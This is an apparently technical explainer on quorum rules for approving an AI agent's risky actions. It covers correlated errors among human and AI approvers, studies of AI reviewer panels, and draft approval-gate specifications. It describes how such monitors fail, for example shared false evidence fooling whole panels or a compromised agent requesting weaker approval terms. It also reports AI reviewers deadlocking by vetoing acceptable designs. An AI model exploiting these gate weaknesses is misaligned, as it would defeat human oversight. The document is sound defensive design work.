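A unanimity rule can tolerate some absences if each participant is a group. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) recommends making each participant a group of servers that run Paxos, so that it keeps working if one server crashes. According to *Consus* (2016), Google's database Spanner works this way. A company could give each of its five seats to a team of three people, any two of whom can approve for the seat. If each person independently approves a sound action 90% of the time, each team approves it 97.2% of the time and all five teams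 approve it 86.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for five individuals. This takes fifteen people, and it lets two members of a team outvote a third who objects, which may be what the company wanted to avoid.

Two-phase commit also suggests requiring unanimity from the services in the running example. Every service has to accept its new secret before the agent cancels the old one, even if most services are ready sooner. The company can require this confirmation from every service and still let three of five approvers decide whether to replace the credentials.

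### Members who endorse both sides

Suppose a thief controls the compliance officer's account, and the other four approvers split evenly between two conflicting proposals, one to cancel the old credentials tonight and one to keep them until Friday. If the thief signs both, each proposal has a majority of three out of five, and the stolen account is the only one in both majorities.

In computer science, a Byzantine member is one that may do anything, including telling different people different things. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) was the first paper to study what quorums need when members can fail this way. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) then presented a replication algorithm that tolerates such failures. Castro and Liskov expected these failures to matter more as attacks and software errors became more common.

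The required numbers follow from two conditions. If f members may be dishonest, the overlap between two quorums, which is at least 2k − N members, must contain at least f + 1 people, so that one of them is honest:

2k − N ≥ f + 1

The group must also be able to act when those f members refuse to take part, so k can be at most N − f. Substituting N − f for k gives N − 2f ≥ f + 1, or N ≥ 3f + 1. At N = 3f + 1, the threshold is 2f + 1.

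| Faulty members (f) | If they can only stop | If they may endorse both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 10 |

For other panel sizes, Vukolić gives the threshold as (N + f + 1)/2, rounded up. A panel of five with one dishonest member therefore needs four approvals. Any two groups of four share at least three people, at least two of whom are honest. The panel can still act if the dishonest member refuses to approve, but not if an honest member is also absent.

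### One gate that executes once

The thief's double signature works only if nobody compares the two proposals. A single gate that receives every approval can compare them and cancel one after executing the other. The company then needs only x + 1 ≤ k ≤ N − y, so three of five approvals are enough even if two accounts are compromised. Without such a gate, it would need five of seven.

The gate has to detect which proposals conflict. It can use an adaptation of Thomas's rule for databases, under which two updates conflict if one changes data that the other relied on. The gate can then cancel any pending proposal based on a list of credentials that has since changed, so the approvers must review the new state of the system before they sign again.

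Relying on one gate creates a different weakness, because approvals stop if it fails. Lamport observes that the easiest way to choose a single value is to let one server take the first proposal it receives, but that no further progress is possible if that server fails. A company can run three copies of the gate under Raft and survive the loss of one. If a copy could also be hacked, the company needs four copies, three of which must agree. The number of human and AI approvers stays the same in both cases, because they still decide whether the action is right and the copies only have to agree on what the approvers decided.

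A hacked gate could also skip the approvals. In Shamir's cheque-signing company, the signing machine holds no secret. It can rebuild the company's key only when three executives insert their cards, and it destroys the key after use. A thief who steals the machine can't sign anything, but someone who secretly alters it might keep a copy of the key the next time the machine rebuilds it.

### Copying a record and judging an action

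Servers in these protocols agree on what to record. Paxos requires a server to accept the first proposal it receives, whatever its merits, and the sites in Thomas's protocol check only that an update is based on current data. If an authorised user asks to delete every customer account, a healthy cluster will delete them from every copy of the data.

A faulty server is easy to define, because identical servers that run the same commands should produce the same results. Approvers, however, have to judge whether the deletion is a good idea, and an approver can be honest, follow every instruction and still be wrong. When three approve and two refuse, the count alone isn't enough to tell who made the mistake.

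This makes x much harder to bound for approvers than for servers. Engineers can keep servers in separate buildings and replace broken ones, but one misleading preview could persuade all five approvers. Servers can also share a fault. Castro and Liskov acknowledged that their method can't mask a software error that occurs in every copy, according to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), a summary of their paper.

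Refusals also differ in how much weight they deserve. In the simplest version of Thomas's scheme, one site's rejection was enough to stop an update, because a site with newer data can detect that the update is out of date. Some approvers' refusals are just as decisive. If the payments owner shows that the preview leaves out one of her components, the plan is defective however many colleagues have signed it, and the gate should send it back. A refusal based on general unease is weaker evidence, so it makes more sense to count it alongside the other verdicts.

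A company can still get a lower bound on x from experience. If a planted test proposal has ever fooled three of its five approvers, x is at least 3, and a threshold of three would not prevent the same mistake.

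## Approvers who make the same mistake

Counting approvals works well when approvers make mistakes independently. If they share evidence, a model or a habit, several of them can make the same mistake, which is called correlated error.

Suppose the head of security, the operations engineer and the AI reviewer all use the company's inventory of services to check a plan to replace its credentials. The inventory omits an old billing component, which will lose access when the agent cancels the old credentials. All three approve because the plan covers every service listed. The action now has three of five approvals, but the second and third add no protection against the omission because all three reviewers relied on the same incomplete inventory.

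The earlier error rates are based on the assumption that approvers err independently. To show how sharing the inventory changes those rates, this example keeps the same figures (each approver approves 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, and one proposal in a hundred is bad) but also assumes that for one in fifty bad proposals, the fault doesn't show in the inventory and everyone who relies on it approves.

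When three of the five approvers approve an action, the odds that it is good now depend on which three they are. If they are the three who share the inventory, the odds are about 42 to 1. If only one of them is from that group, the odds are 909 to 1, because the other two approvers who read the inventory have refused, so the inventory can't have hidden the fault. A company that considers a wrongful approval a hundred times worse than a wrongful block should stop the first action and allow the second.

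### More approvers, same threshold

Suppose the company responds by adding two approvers who use their own evidence, and leaves the threshold at three. The three who share the inventory can still authorise the action by themselves, so the false record does as much damage as before. There are also more people who might approve a bad action for other reasons:

| Rule | Approvers relying on the inventory | Bad actions that pass | Good actions that pass |
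|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | None | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2.8% | 99.1% |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 4.5% | 99.98% |
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 0.96% | 99.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 0.43% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 0.02% | 59.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 2.0% | 59.0% |

The two new approvers help only if the number of required approvals also rises. Requiring four of seven approvals lets through about a third as many bad actions as requiring three of five, and slightly more good ones.

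Unanimity works well here as long as at least one approver has separate evidence. If all five rely on the inventory, unanimity gives the company little protection. It passes 2% of bad actions, about two thousand times as many as it would with independent approvers, and still blocks 41% of good ones.

### Counting faults instead of approvers

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose measuring this weakness by the smallest number of separate faults that could affect enough approvers to authorise an action. A fault may be a stale record that misleads several approvers or an error by a single approver. When three of the five approvers share the inventory, the number is one under a three-of-five rule, two under a four-of-five rule, and three under unanimity.

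He and Yu prove that a panel of any size can have a count of one, meaning that one fault is enough to authorise a bad action. They also prove that adding approvers at a fixed threshold can never raise the count, because any group that could already authorise the action still can, and the same faults still affect that group. Adding approvers can even lower the count. If two of five approvers share a record and the threshold is three, it takes two faults to authorise a bad action. If a sixth approver joins and uses the same record, it takes one.

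The number of faults needed to mislead the approvers depends on how far back someone traces their evidence. Two approvers who use separate interfaces seem to require two faults, but if both interfaces query the same database, one is enough. Discovering a shared source can lower the count but never raise it, so a company that has done little tracing will tend to overrate its panel. He and Yu would therefore have the gate treat evidence of unknown origin as shared.

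These results prove which approvers a fault can reach, but they don't give the probability of a mistake. An approver who reads a false record may notice that something is wrong, and approvers with entirely separate evidence can still err at the same time by chance.

The paper also simulates three reviewers who fail at rates the authors chose. When a fault was present and all three shared the faulty evidence, a two-of-three rule approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Giving the reviewers different model labels but the same evidence only lowered this to 96.8%, while giving them separate evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The simulated reviewers had no judgment of their own, so the simulation checks the arithmetic but can't measure how often a real model would believe a false record.

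He and Yu wrote 120 test tasks, but they report no results from real models. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a database copy that is still handling three queries. A monitoring service wrongly reports no activity, while the network logs and the database's own status both show the traffic. Three reviewers who all rely on the monitoring service cannot see the problem. If each checks a different source, two of them can outvote the one with the false report.

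### Honest approvers, wrong answer

An approver in this position has broken no rule, so the protections against stolen accounts and double signatures don't catch the mistake. In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), He and Yu prove that no rule based on the votes alone can guarantee that an approved action is good. Two situations can have the same approvers, signatures and votes even though the inventory is complete in only one of them. A rule based only on the votes must give the same result in both.

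Something outside the vote therefore has to tie the decision to the facts. He and Yu list four options: a mechanical check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many approvers will make the same mistake. In the running example, requiring every service to confirm its new secret is a mechanical check. If the gate gets its list of services from recent log-ins instead of the inventory, it may find the billing component that all three approvers missed.

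The paper also proves that if a shared cause makes enough approvers endorse a bad action, the chance of a wrongful approval is at least the chance of that cause occurring. In the example, the risk under the three-of-five rule therefore can't fall below 2% while the three approvers rely on the inventory, however careful all five become in other respects.

For the case where a company does have a limit on shared mistakes, He and Yu derive conditions for the threshold. Suppose up to f accounts are compromised, up to e honest approvers may wrongly approve the same bad action, and up to u honest approvers may fail to approve a good one. The threshold must then satisfy:

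f + e + 1 ≤ k ≤ N − f − u

This is the earlier worst-case inequality, with honest mistakes added to stolen accounts. If the approvers choose between rival proposals, the overlap condition also applies, but it counts only the f stolen accounts, because honest approvers won't sign two contradictory proposals even when they are mistaken. Their errors therefore can't produce two conflicting decisions.

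He and Yu illustrate this with invented numbers for seven AI approvers, one of them compromised. If all seven are copies of one model, they suppose that five may wrongly approve a bad action together and two may fail to approve a good one. Blocking bad actions requires a threshold of seven, but passing good ones requires a threshold of four or less, so no threshold works. In a more varied panel, only two may wrongly approve together and one may fail to approve a good action. A threshold of four or five then works for a single proposal, but only five works if there may be rival proposals.

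### Measuring how often approvers err together

A company can estimate e by planting bad proposals and recording who approves each one. Looking at the approvers two at a time isn't enough. Suppose two panels of three each review four bad proposals:

| Bad proposal | Who approves on panel 1 | Who approves on panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B and C | Nobody |
| Second | A | A and B |
| Third | B | A and C |
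| Fourth | C | B and C |

On both panels, each approver is wrong twice, and each pair is wrong together once. Yet under a two-of-three rule, panel 1 lets one bad proposal through and panel 2 lets through three. Under unanimity, panel 1 lets one through and panel 2 lets through none. Because individual and pairwise error counts miss this difference, the company should directly count how often enough approvers are wrong together to pass a bad proposal.

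Measuring rare failures takes many tests. If a company plants 300 bad proposals and never sees three approvers fooled together, the true rate could still be about 1%. The estimate also goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest letting it expire after about 30 days, or sooner if anyone changes an approver's model, its tools or the documents it consults. Until the company has a new estimate, the gate would use a stricter threshold or pass decisions to people.

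### Choosing approvers who differ

Another proposal, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), varies the panel by selecting AI reviewers from different model families and giving them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. It limits how closely any two reviewers' past errors may match, with a stricter limit for actions that could do more damage. Reviewers in some roles can veto an action if they are confident enough. The selection follows a fixed procedure that the gate can repeat, so nobody can substitute a more lenient panel undetected.

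The authors tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios. One resembles the running example: an agent wants to replace a database credential, but the evidence doesn't show whether the services that use it are ready. The right response is to refuse or to ask for the missing information. The main results exclude such ambiguous cases and come from scenarios that the authors had not used to tune the system:

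| Reviewer | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, checking itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Varied panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of copies did no better than one agent checking its own work. The varied panel did better, but some of the improvement may come from stronger reviewers, because its pool included two frontier models while the copies all ran on a small, fast model. When all reviewers had generic instructions instead of specialised ones, the share of unsafe actions approved rose from 0.3% to 14.8%.

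In a separate simulation, He and Yu resampled the reviewers' recorded verdicts so that their errors coincided more or less often. The varied panel approved 0.1% of unsafe actions when errors were uncorrelated and 8.4% when they were fully correlated. Using different models therefore helps only to the extent that they make their mistakes on different actions.

The design also leaves one way for reviewers to make the same mistake. Each reviewer gets its own view of the live system, but all of them receive the same evidence file from the agent that proposed the action. If that file contains a false reading, reviewers from four different model families may all accept it. A second source of evidence may be more useful than a second supplier, although companies tend to think of variety as using different suppliers.

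When approvers use separate evidence and all must approve, one bad source can block a good action. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports an exploratory test in which frontier models checked payments, sometimes against falsified records. Requiring all three approvals blocked 31% of correct payments, while requiring two of three blocked none. No fraudulent payments were approved under either rule.

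### How AI groups behave under agreement rules

Approvers built on the same model agree easily. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, had groups of agents discuss exam-style questions until enough of them agreed on an answer. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, Llama 3, in a version with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They differed only in the persona that each one played. The results for the smaller model on a general-knowledge test were:

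| Agreement required | Correct answers | Groups that agreed in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 53.2% | 80.0% |
| Two thirds | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| Unanimity | 54.2% | 59.5% |

The differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A single agent that reasoned step by step scored 53.1%, so discussion also added almost nothing. The majority and two-thirds rules probably behave alike because they can require the same number of agents, as they do in a group of three. Unanimity took longer, but more than 90% of groups had reached it by the third round.

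This is roughly what one would expect if the agents made the same mistakes. The last agent to agree adds little when it has the same knowledge as the others and has just read their answers. Kaesberg also found that the agents tended to agree, and often polished the first answer instead of offering their own. On another set of questions, average scores rose under almost every decision rule when each agent had to draft an answer before the discussion. This is another reason for a gate to collect verdicts separately.

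One result favours stricter agreement rules. Some questions came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and groups with stricter rules tended to be better at recognising this. An approver who has to notice that a service is missing from a preview faces a similar problem, although a reading test is only weak evidence about credentials.

When approvers have different priorities, requiring unanimity can block acceptable proposals. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) had six AI reviewers judge six technical designs, all of which met the study's fixed requirements. Three reviewers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, and each had its own concern, such as simplicity, cost or the quality of the proofs. The group accepted none of the designs when any reviewer could veto, but accepted all six when it averaged the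 reviewers' scores and approved anything above 0.6.

Reviewers concerned with proofs vetoed the efficient designs, and reviewers concerned with efficiency vetoed the ones with the clearest proofs. The AI reviewers also designed their own rules, which required wide support and an answer to every concrete objection. Two designs passed under these rules, and after one revision three did.

This was a single run with six designs, so it shows only that such a deadlock can happen. It doesn't show that the veto wrongly blocked six designs, because a design can meet the minimum requirements and still be a poor choice. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz didn't test a simple majority of the reviewers' recommendations, which would have been the most useful comparison for an approval gate. Still, the deadlock points to a real conflict, because giving approvers different concerns makes them less likely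 to overlook the same fault but also makes it more likely that at least one of them will object.

Groups can also fail to agree when nobody has a reason to object. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports 600 simulations with groups of 4, 8 or 16 cooperative agents. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposed a number, explained its choice, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. Each simulation ended when two thirds of the group voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the agents then held the same number and at least one had started with it.

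Only 41.6% of the runs succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16, and most failures happened because groups ran out of time. A warning that saboteurs might be present lowered the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were no saboteurs in either case. When the researchers added saboteurs, groups seldom settled on an invalid result, but mostly failed to settle at all. An approval panel that failed in this way would wrongly block actions.

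The models had only 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger one succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, so current frontier models may do much better. The task was also harder than approving an action. Stopping required two thirds of the agents, but success required every agent to hold the same number, so they had to be unanimous on the content of the decision. Approvers vote yes or no on a fixed proposal and don't have to work out its content together. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against asking a group of agents to negotiate a plan than against asking them to vote on one.

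### Rubber-stamping and diffused responsibility

People share mistakes too, often because they rely on each other. An approver who rubber-stamps a proposal doesn't examine it. Diffused responsibility, which Schrock warned about, can also leave a proposal unexamined. If the operations engineer assumes that security has checked the plan, and security assumes that the engineer has, both may approve it without either having examined it.

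Many hospitals have a version of this problem, because they require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving about 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of those doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 of them independently. In more than nine cases out of ten, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. Where the check was compulsory, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

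Errors were less common when the check was optional and nurses chose to do it. Perhaps people look harder when they have a reason to ask for a second opinion, but the study only observed what nurses did, so the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways. It also included too few independent checks to establish how well those work. It mostly measured the usual practice of telling the second person the answer first, which makes the second check add less than an independent one would.

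A second approver can make things worse. Suppose a person who knows she alone is responsible approves 5% of bad actions. Suppose also that when the company requires two approvals, each person becomes less careful. If their errors are independent, the pair does better than the one careful person only if each approves less than about 22% of bad actions, since 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05. If the second person mostly copies the first, the pair may be no better than one careless approver.

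Besides keeping the verdicts separate, a company can give each approver specific evidence to check. For example, the gate can prompt the operations engineer to compare the plan with recent log-ins and the head of security to compare it with the inventory. Requiring distinct approvers prevents one person from voting twice, but it doesn't ensure that they check different evidence.

The threshold has to match how the company divides the work. A majority is suitable when approvers use different sources to answer the same question, such as whether the plan covers every service, because two approvers with accurate sources can outvote one with a false source. When each approver answers a different question, the company needs every check to pass. If security confirms the theft, compliance confirms that the paperwork is in order, and the engineer confirms the timing, but the payments owner finds that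 her service will go down, a vote of three to one doesn't make her wrong. The company can still use a majority among several approvers to decide each check.

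## Writing a quorum rule that software can enforce

A committee can argue about what its rule means. A software gate can't, so whoever writes the rule has to settle in advance the cases that a committee would settle on the day. "Three of five must approve" leaves most of them open:

| What the rule must state | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Who may approve | Somebody with a valid login but no seat on the panel approves |
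| N and k | The gate lowers the threshold when an approver leaves |
| Which exact action they approve | The agent edits the proposal after the vote |
| That approvals come from different people with different keys | One person approves twice from two accounts |
| Whether the proposer may approve | "Two approvals" means the proposer and one colleague |
| How long an approval lasts | A thief adds a third approval to two old ones |
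| What silence and refusal do | One developer treats a refusal as a missing yes, another as a veto |
| Who has a veto, and how they use it | A hold-out blocks the action without saying why |
| What happens at the deadline | The proposal stays open until somebody gives in |
| Who may change the rule | Two people lower a threshold of four to two |

Published designs differ on some of these points, including what a single refusal does. Several also require unanimity where a company thinks it has asked for less.

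### The fields of EP-QUORUM

EP-QUORUM, a specification by Schrock, is the most detailed of these designs on who approved what. It is an Internet-Draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. Revision 04 is dated 6 September 2026. EP-QUORUM, like AIGA and counter-sign, discussed below, is an individual's proposal, not a standard. Such drafts lapse after six months unless the author renews them.

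A company that uses EP-QUORUM writes a policy with these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| mode | "threshold" (any k approvers) or "ordered" (a fixed sequence) | None |
| required | The threshold, k | None |
| approvers | The list of roles and who holds each | None |
| distinct_humans | Whether each person may fill only one slot | True |
| window_sec | The longest time, in seconds, between the first approval and any later one | 900 |
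| ordered_chain | Whether each approval must build on the finished one before it | False |
| ordered_chain_profile | The version of the chaining method | None; required with a chain |

N has no field of its own, because it is the number of people on the list.

Each approver signs a record that contains two hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. One hash covers the action, so an approval to replace one set of credentials can't be used to replace another. The second covers the policy, so approvals collected under a three-of-five policy don't count after the company moves to four of five. The gate must also get the policy from a source it already trusts. If it accepted whatever policy arrived with the approvals, an attacker could send two approvals and a policy that requires only two.

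EP-QUORUM counts only people, who normally sign with a key on their own device after a fingerprint or PIN check, so the AI reviewer in the running example couldn't sign. The company could require approval from three of the four people and, separately, from the AI reviewer, but that would give the AI reviewer a veto.

### The gate's ten checks

Before the action runs, the gate makes ten checks and refuses at the first failure:

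1. The policy has a known mode, a threshold of at least one and at least one listed approver.
2. Every signature is valid.
3. Every approval is for this exact action.
4. Every signer is on the list in the role they signed under.
5. Nobody signed twice, and the proposer didn't sign.
6. No two approvals come from the same key.
7. There are at least k approvals.
8. In ordered mode, the signers follow the order of the list and their time stamps increase.
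9. If the policy requires a chain, each approval builds on the finished one before it.
10. Every time stamp falls within the window that opened with the first approval.

The fifth check compares names and the sixth compares keys, because somebody could register one security key under two names. Neither check catches a person who registers two names and two keys. Only whoever enrols the approvers can prevent that. A company can switch off the fifth check by setting distinct_humans to false, but it can't switch off the sixth.

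The ninth check replaces one that didn't work. Up to revision 03, each approver signed a reference to the previous approver's request, which exists before that person has signed anything, so somebody could prepare all the requests in advance and collect the signatures in reverse order. In revision 04, each approver signs a hash of the previous approver's finished signature, so the second signature can't exist before the first. This proves the order of the signatures, but not that the second approver read anything. Schrock has no formal proof of the new method yet.

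For high-value ordered policies, Schrock recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions, to stop a dishonest system from giving each person a different story. But evidence from nurses' double checks supports hiding them, since people who see a colleague's answer first rarely check independently. A company could compromise by showing everyone the same proposal and evidence while hiding the earlier decisions.

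### How unanimity gets in unnoticed

Ordered mode can easily create a unanimity rule by accident. A two-of-three policy in ordered mode requires approval from the first two people on the list, in that order. The third person may sign after them but can't stand in for either, so each of the first two has a veto. If each person approves a sound action 90% of the time, any two of three will approve it 97.2% of the time, but the first two will both approve it only 81% of the time. With three of five, the figures are 99.1% for any three and 72.9% for the first three. The waits also add up, because the second person can't sign until the first has finished.

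One invalid signature also causes the whole set to fail. Suppose the threshold is three and four people approve, but a fault on one device corrupts the fourth signature. The gate refuses the set even though it contains three valid approvals. A fourth approval that arrives after the window has closed has the same effect. Schrock limits the problem by having the software that collects approvals test each one and leave out any that fail. But a bug in that software, or an attacker who can add one bad signature to the set, can still delay an action that has enough support. In threshold mode, the remedy is to remove the bad signature and submit the rest again.

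The default window is only 900 seconds, or fifteen minutes. In the earlier example, the first three approvers respond after five minutes, twenty minutes and one hour. If each approval is stamped with the time at which the approver gave it, the second falls just inside the window and the third misses it by forty minutes, so the majority that would have formed within an hour never forms. A short window gives a thief less time to break into a third account once two people have approved, but a company should set a longer one if its approvers aren't waiting at their desks. The gate also needs its own trusted clock, because somebody could backdate the time stamps that the check compares.

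The effect of a refusal is less clear. The ten checks count only approvals, so a request with three approvals and two refusals would pass a three-of-five policy. But a signed refusal is final, and a denied authorisation can never become an approved one. If "authorisation" means one approver's signature, the refusal applies only to that approver. If it means the whole request, any approver can veto it. A company that adopts EP-QUORUM should write down which meaning it intends.

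*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the companion draft on which EP-QUORUM builds, guards against accidental unanimity by requiring a test in which exactly m of n approvers have signed. The gate must accept this set, so that developers don't end up "silently replacing m-of-n with n-of-n". They can easily make this mistake by writing a program that goes down the list and stops at the first missing signature, which enforces unanimity whatever threshold the policy contains.

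Most of the tests for EP-QUORUM check whether a gate is too lenient. Of the eleven in its main table, nine check that a gate refuses a bad set of approvals and two check that it accepts a good one. Schrock considers leniency the more dangerous fault, which is reasonable for security, but a gate that refuses everything would still pass nine of the eleven tests.

The companion draft also distinguishes a refusal from a check that couldn't be completed. Its gate returns "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate", for example "indeterminate" when a directory server doesn't respond as the gate checks whether a key is still valid. Both "refuse" and "indeterminate" block the action, but an operator who sees "indeterminate" knows to repair the server, while one who sees only "refused" may look for an objection that nobody made.

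### Key shares are not approvals

A company might try to enforce its threshold of three with Shamir's secret sharing instead, by giving each approver one piece of the agent's credential. Schrock warns that restoring a secret proves only that somebody combined enough pieces. Three people may not have reviewed the action, or even taken part. One person may have collected the pieces from a shared backup, or an approver may have handed hers over last month for another job.

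The credential is also not tied to one action. Once three people have restored it to replace a password, whoever holds it can use it to delete a database. Schrock therefore forbids calling such a scheme EP-QUORUM authorisation unless each key-share holder also reviews and signs the action. The two methods can work together, with signatures showing who approved what and key shares making the gate harder to bypass.

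### Votes received and votes in favour

SW4RM is a protocol for coordinating AI agents, in which a coordinator asks several reviewers, called critics, to vote on a proposal. Its *Failure Semantics Extension* (SW4-001, 2026), an early draft by the project, proposes what to do when some critics don't answer. By default it requires at least half of the critics and calls this a majority. Two out of four critics are therefore enough, which is the rounding error described earlier.

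The larger problem is that the coordinator counts every vote received, for or against, so three no votes from five critics meet the requirement. This is an attendance quorum, and a company that reads "majority" as majority approval has no approval threshold until it writes one elsewhere. The extension also has a setting that requires every critic to vote, though not to agree. Under that setting, one unreachable critic is enough to prevent a decision.

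If too few votes arrive in time, the matter goes to a person by default. The standard window is 300 seconds, but SW4RM suggests 600 for plans and only 180 for deployments, because software often checks deployments. Replacing live credentials would presumably count as a deployment, so a human critic would have three minutes. The coordinator logs late votes but doesn't count them, which at least keeps the result from changing after the agent has acted.

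SW4RM also recommends adjusting the required number to the critics available. But it warns that attackers may knock critics offline, and each critic they remove could then lower the requirement.

### A 3–2 split with two answers

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes a review for updates to AI agents. The draft expired on 30 July 2026, but its procedure is a useful example of two sensible rules that can conflict. Five AI reviewers, called Wardens, each classify a proposed update. If a "supermajority (e.g., 3-of-5)" calls it low-risk, the system approves it automatically. If any Warden calls it high-risk, or if the Wardens disagree, the update goes to a human board, where, for example, three of five members must sign.

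Three of five is a simple majority, so the label is wrong. More seriously, if three Wardens say low-risk and two say high-risk, both rules apply. One developer may test for the three favourable verdicts first and install the update, while another may test for disagreement first and send it to the board, and both could fairly claim to have followed the draft.

If disagreement takes priority, automatic approval requires all five Wardens to approve. If each Warden rates a sound update correctly 90% of the time, 41% of sound updates would go to people, compared with under 1% if three favourable verdicts take priority. This form of unanimity is fairly mild, because one dissent takes some of the board's time but doesn't block the update. Aylward may well want this for software that rewrites itself, but then the threshold of three has no effect.

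### Approve, reject or escalate

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* avoids the collision with a single function that considers the outcomes in a fixed order. It uses an approval threshold k, a rejection threshold r and a list of reviewers with a veto:

- Reject if a reviewer with a veto has rejected the action, or if at least r reviewers have.
- Otherwise, approve if at least k reviewers have approved it.
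- Otherwise, escalate.

Every set of votes leads to exactly one outcome. Suppose five reviewers vote 3–2 in favor of an action and nobody with a veto has rejected it. With k = 3 and r = 3, the function approves. With k = 3 and r = 2, it rejects. With k = 4 and r = 3, it escalates, because neither side has enough votes.

The order of the steps settles the result only if the gate has all the votes. With seven reviewers and k = r = 3, three could approve and three reject. The function would reject, but a gate that acts at the third approval may already have carried out the action. A company can prevent this by choosing thresholds that add up to more than N, so that one panel can't meet both. If they add up to exactly N + 1, a panel in which everyone votes yes or no always reaches a decision. If either threshold is higher, even a full yes-or-no vote can meet neither, and the action can then be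 escalated.

In this function, a reviewer with a veto blocks an action only by rejecting it. A reviewer whose approval is mandatory also blocks it by not responding, for example because they are asleep. Companies that want a specialist to be able to stop bad plans usually need to give them only a veto.

The prototype has seven reviewers of five types: two that check policy, two that check what depends on the system, one for risk, one for simulation, and one that links to a person. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two types. A high-risk action needs four from at least three types, which makes it harder for reviewers with the same blind spot to approve it alone. For protected systems, the two dependency reviewers and the person also have vetoes. Four of seven is only a simple majority, so the extra strictness comes from requiring different types of reviewer and allowing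 vetoes.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* allows a "break-glass" procedure for emergencies. The required votes may change, but the system still records the decision and somebody must review it afterwards. The agent's temporary permission lasts a median of 120 seconds, compared with 300 for ordinary destructive actions.

### One refusal as a veto

In *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), an action needs approvals from a set number of people, each with their own key, but a single refusal ends the request immediately and permanently. Under a three-of-five policy, a request can therefore still pass if two people don't respond, but it fails if anyone refuses.

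Suppose a rule requires three approvals from five approvers and no refusals, and each approver independently approves 90% of sound actions, wrongly refuses 5% and fails to respond to 5%. If the gate waits for everyone, a sound action passes 77.3% of the time, about halfway between unanimity (59.0%) and a simple majority rule (99.1%). If the gate instead acts as soon as it has three approvals, a refusal can arrive too late. With four approvers in favour and one against, responding in random order, the refusal arrives in time to block the action in 60% of cases. A careful approver who takes longer than the others to read the proposal is the most likely to respond too late.

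Kumaresan has a good way to handle approvers who don't respond. Every request has a default outcome that applies when time runs out, and the system signs a record of it, so an auditor can tell a timeout from a lost message. If the policy requires more than one approver, the default can't be approval.

The agent signs the request, which lists the permitted approvers, the number required, the timeout and the default. Kumaresan's verification steps check the signatures and apply those terms, but they don't compare the terms with the company's own policy, so a compromised agent could ask for one approval where the company requires three. The gate should therefore look up the right terms itself, as EP-QUORUM requires.

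### Services already in use

AWS sells a service similar to the five-approver example. In AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, five approvers receive an email about a protected operation, which runs automatically once three approve. A refusal has the same effect as no response. AWS also rechecks the requester's ordinary permissions before running the operation, so approval doesn't restore a permission the requester has since lost.

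AWS requires unanimity only when the company sets up a team. Every person invited must accept within 24 hours, and if one declines, the team stays inactive. Unanimity is sensible at this stage because somebody who never accepts would have been an absent approver from the first day, and nothing urgent is waiting yet. When an existing team invites a new member, the old team keeps working while the invitation is pending, according to AWS's *Update an approval team*.

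Two later changes address weaknesses that a threshold doesn't. An administrator who could reset an approver's login could also vote in that person's name. Since February 2026, AWS (2026) has required a six-digit code, sent to the approver's registered email address, for every vote. That helps less if the same administrator runs the company's email. In March, AWS introduced test requests that show which approvers still respond, and it recommends running one every 90 days (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). Without these tests, a company may not learn that three of its five approvers have left until it needs their votes.

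Snowflake, a cloud data company, made a similar service generally available in August 2026, according to its *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026). The protected operations include changes to the guardrails on Snowflake's AI features. The rules differ from those of AWS in ways that a customer could easily miss. *Multi-party Approval* states that one rejection ends a request immediately, and that the requester's own approval counts by default if the requester is on the list. A request that needs the default two approvals may therefore need only one other person's approval. After approval, the requester has three days to run exactly the same command, while AWS runs the operation at once. People may notice a mistake during the delay, but the system may also change before the command runs.

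The sample policies in Snowflake's *CREATE MULTI PARTY APPROVAL POLICY* show how hard these rules are to get right. One rule requires three approvals from a list of three administrators and doesn't let requesters approve their own requests. If any of the three makes a request, only two people can approve it, so the request can never pass. A second rule in the same policy requires only two approvals to change the policy itself, and one of them may be the requester's. Two administrators could therefore remove the requirement for three. Snowflake advises protecting the policy at least as strictly as anything it covers.

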